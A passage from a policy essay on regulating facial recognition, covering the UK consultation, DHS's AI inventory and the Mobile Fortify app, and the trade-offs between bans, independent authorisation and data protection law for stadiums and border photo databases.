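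The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament by mid-November. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics and public cameras as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses, what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, and whether the regulator would have enough money.

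Uses of face recognition have continued to expand in the meantime. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Checking on offenders may well be worthwhile, but it is a different job from finding people police already want to arrest. Harkness (2026) writes in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* that, on the day of the government's announcement, the *Guardian* and Liberty reported Home Office plans to use live facial recognition for immigration enforcement, after a trial at the ferry port of Holyhead.

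### The American inventory

The United States tries to expose new uses partly by requiring federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. Under the Trump administration's policy, officials must presume that some uses, including many in law enforcement and biometrics, are "high-impact" and manage their risks more strictly. But they can decide that a particular system isn't high-impact, and FedScoop found that DHS appeared to do this often.

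Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's usual justification, that a person reviews the software's output, a fallacy. ICE officials reportedly described a match in Mobile Fortify as "definitive", which supports her objection because an officer who believes that does little reviewing.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency. In February, however, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had found the required information in the January inventory. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) presents both assessments and notes that the entries reveal little about how well the immigration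 tools perform. An entry can have every required field filled in without showing how often an app names the wrong person.

FedScoop reported that DHS later published an update on how it manages the risks of high-impact systems, months after the 3 April deadline. Late disclosure is a general weakness of inventories. ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, and journalists revealed it that June, but the inventory listing it came out in January 2026, about eight months after the first scans. Listing a system also does not restrict its use.

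### Bans, authorisation or existing law

Some critics want face recognition banned, with few exceptions or none. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, told the British consultation that it should be illegal in most cases and allowed only in very specific circumstances. Hartzog and Selinger argue for a complete ban and object to everyday uses as well as police ones.

Others would allow searches that an independent party has approved and can audit. In a response published by Brunel University, Gikay (2026) proposed independent approval for the more sensitive police deployments and a tiered system for searching databases that police do not own, with stricter approval for riskier searches. Liberty would ban live recognition unless there is a serious need and independent authorisation, much as the EU does. In practice this is close to Gikay's position. The main difference is that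 Liberty's model requires police to justify an exception to a ban.

Few participants in the British debate argue that existing law is enough to govern police use of facial recognition. The ICO, which enforces data protection law, comes closest. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it insists that data protection law must remain central, while welcoming the attempt to make the rules clearer. The view that existing law is enough has more support when applied to businesses, and it was the Home Office's starting point for shops.

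A stadium gallery is the easier test case. Suppose a club holds the face templates of 35,000 volunteers. A ban like Portland's would remove the gallery, and fans would go back to phone tickets, which already work well. Entry would be somewhat slower, and the club would lose some protection against ticket resale. A ban that covered only police use would leave the gallery intact.

Requiring a judge's authorisation would help if police asked to search a club's facial recognition database, because the judge could refuse. It would not stop a club from using its own cameras against its legal opponents, as Madison Square Garden did, unless the rules also applied to private owners. Existing data protection law works surprisingly well here, at least in Europe. Spain's regulator fined the football club Osasuna without a new statute, and the EDPB's reasoning would push clubs towards keeping templates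 on fans' phones. Most of the United States has no equivalent law.

Border photographs are much harder to protect. A ban on face recognition would shut down the matching service, but the government would keep the pictures because it needs them for passports and visas. A later government could repeal the ban and rebuild the gallery by computing new templates from the stored photographs. Airports would lose their automatic gates while the ban lasted. A narrower ban could forbid face searches of travellers' photographs away from the border. This would allow the gates but prohibit what Mobile Fortify does, though Congress would have to pass the ban and could later repeal it.

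Data protection law is weakest for border control. The EDPB left border control out of its opinion, and both European and American law let governments use the photographs for purposes that legislation authorises. Requiring authorisation to search the gallery fits better, since the gallery will exist anyway. Under the Entry/Exit System, police requests already go through a separate office.

A national police service could afford independent approval of retrospective searches, although the usual objection is that it would be too slow. British police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on their national database. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 28 full-time staff, though ten minutes may be too little to question a request properly. For a scan in the street, a ten-minute review would remove most of the speed that ICE gives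 as its reason for using the app. The officer would have to explain why she wanted to identify someone before she knew who it was, and in many of the reported scans she might have had no good answer.
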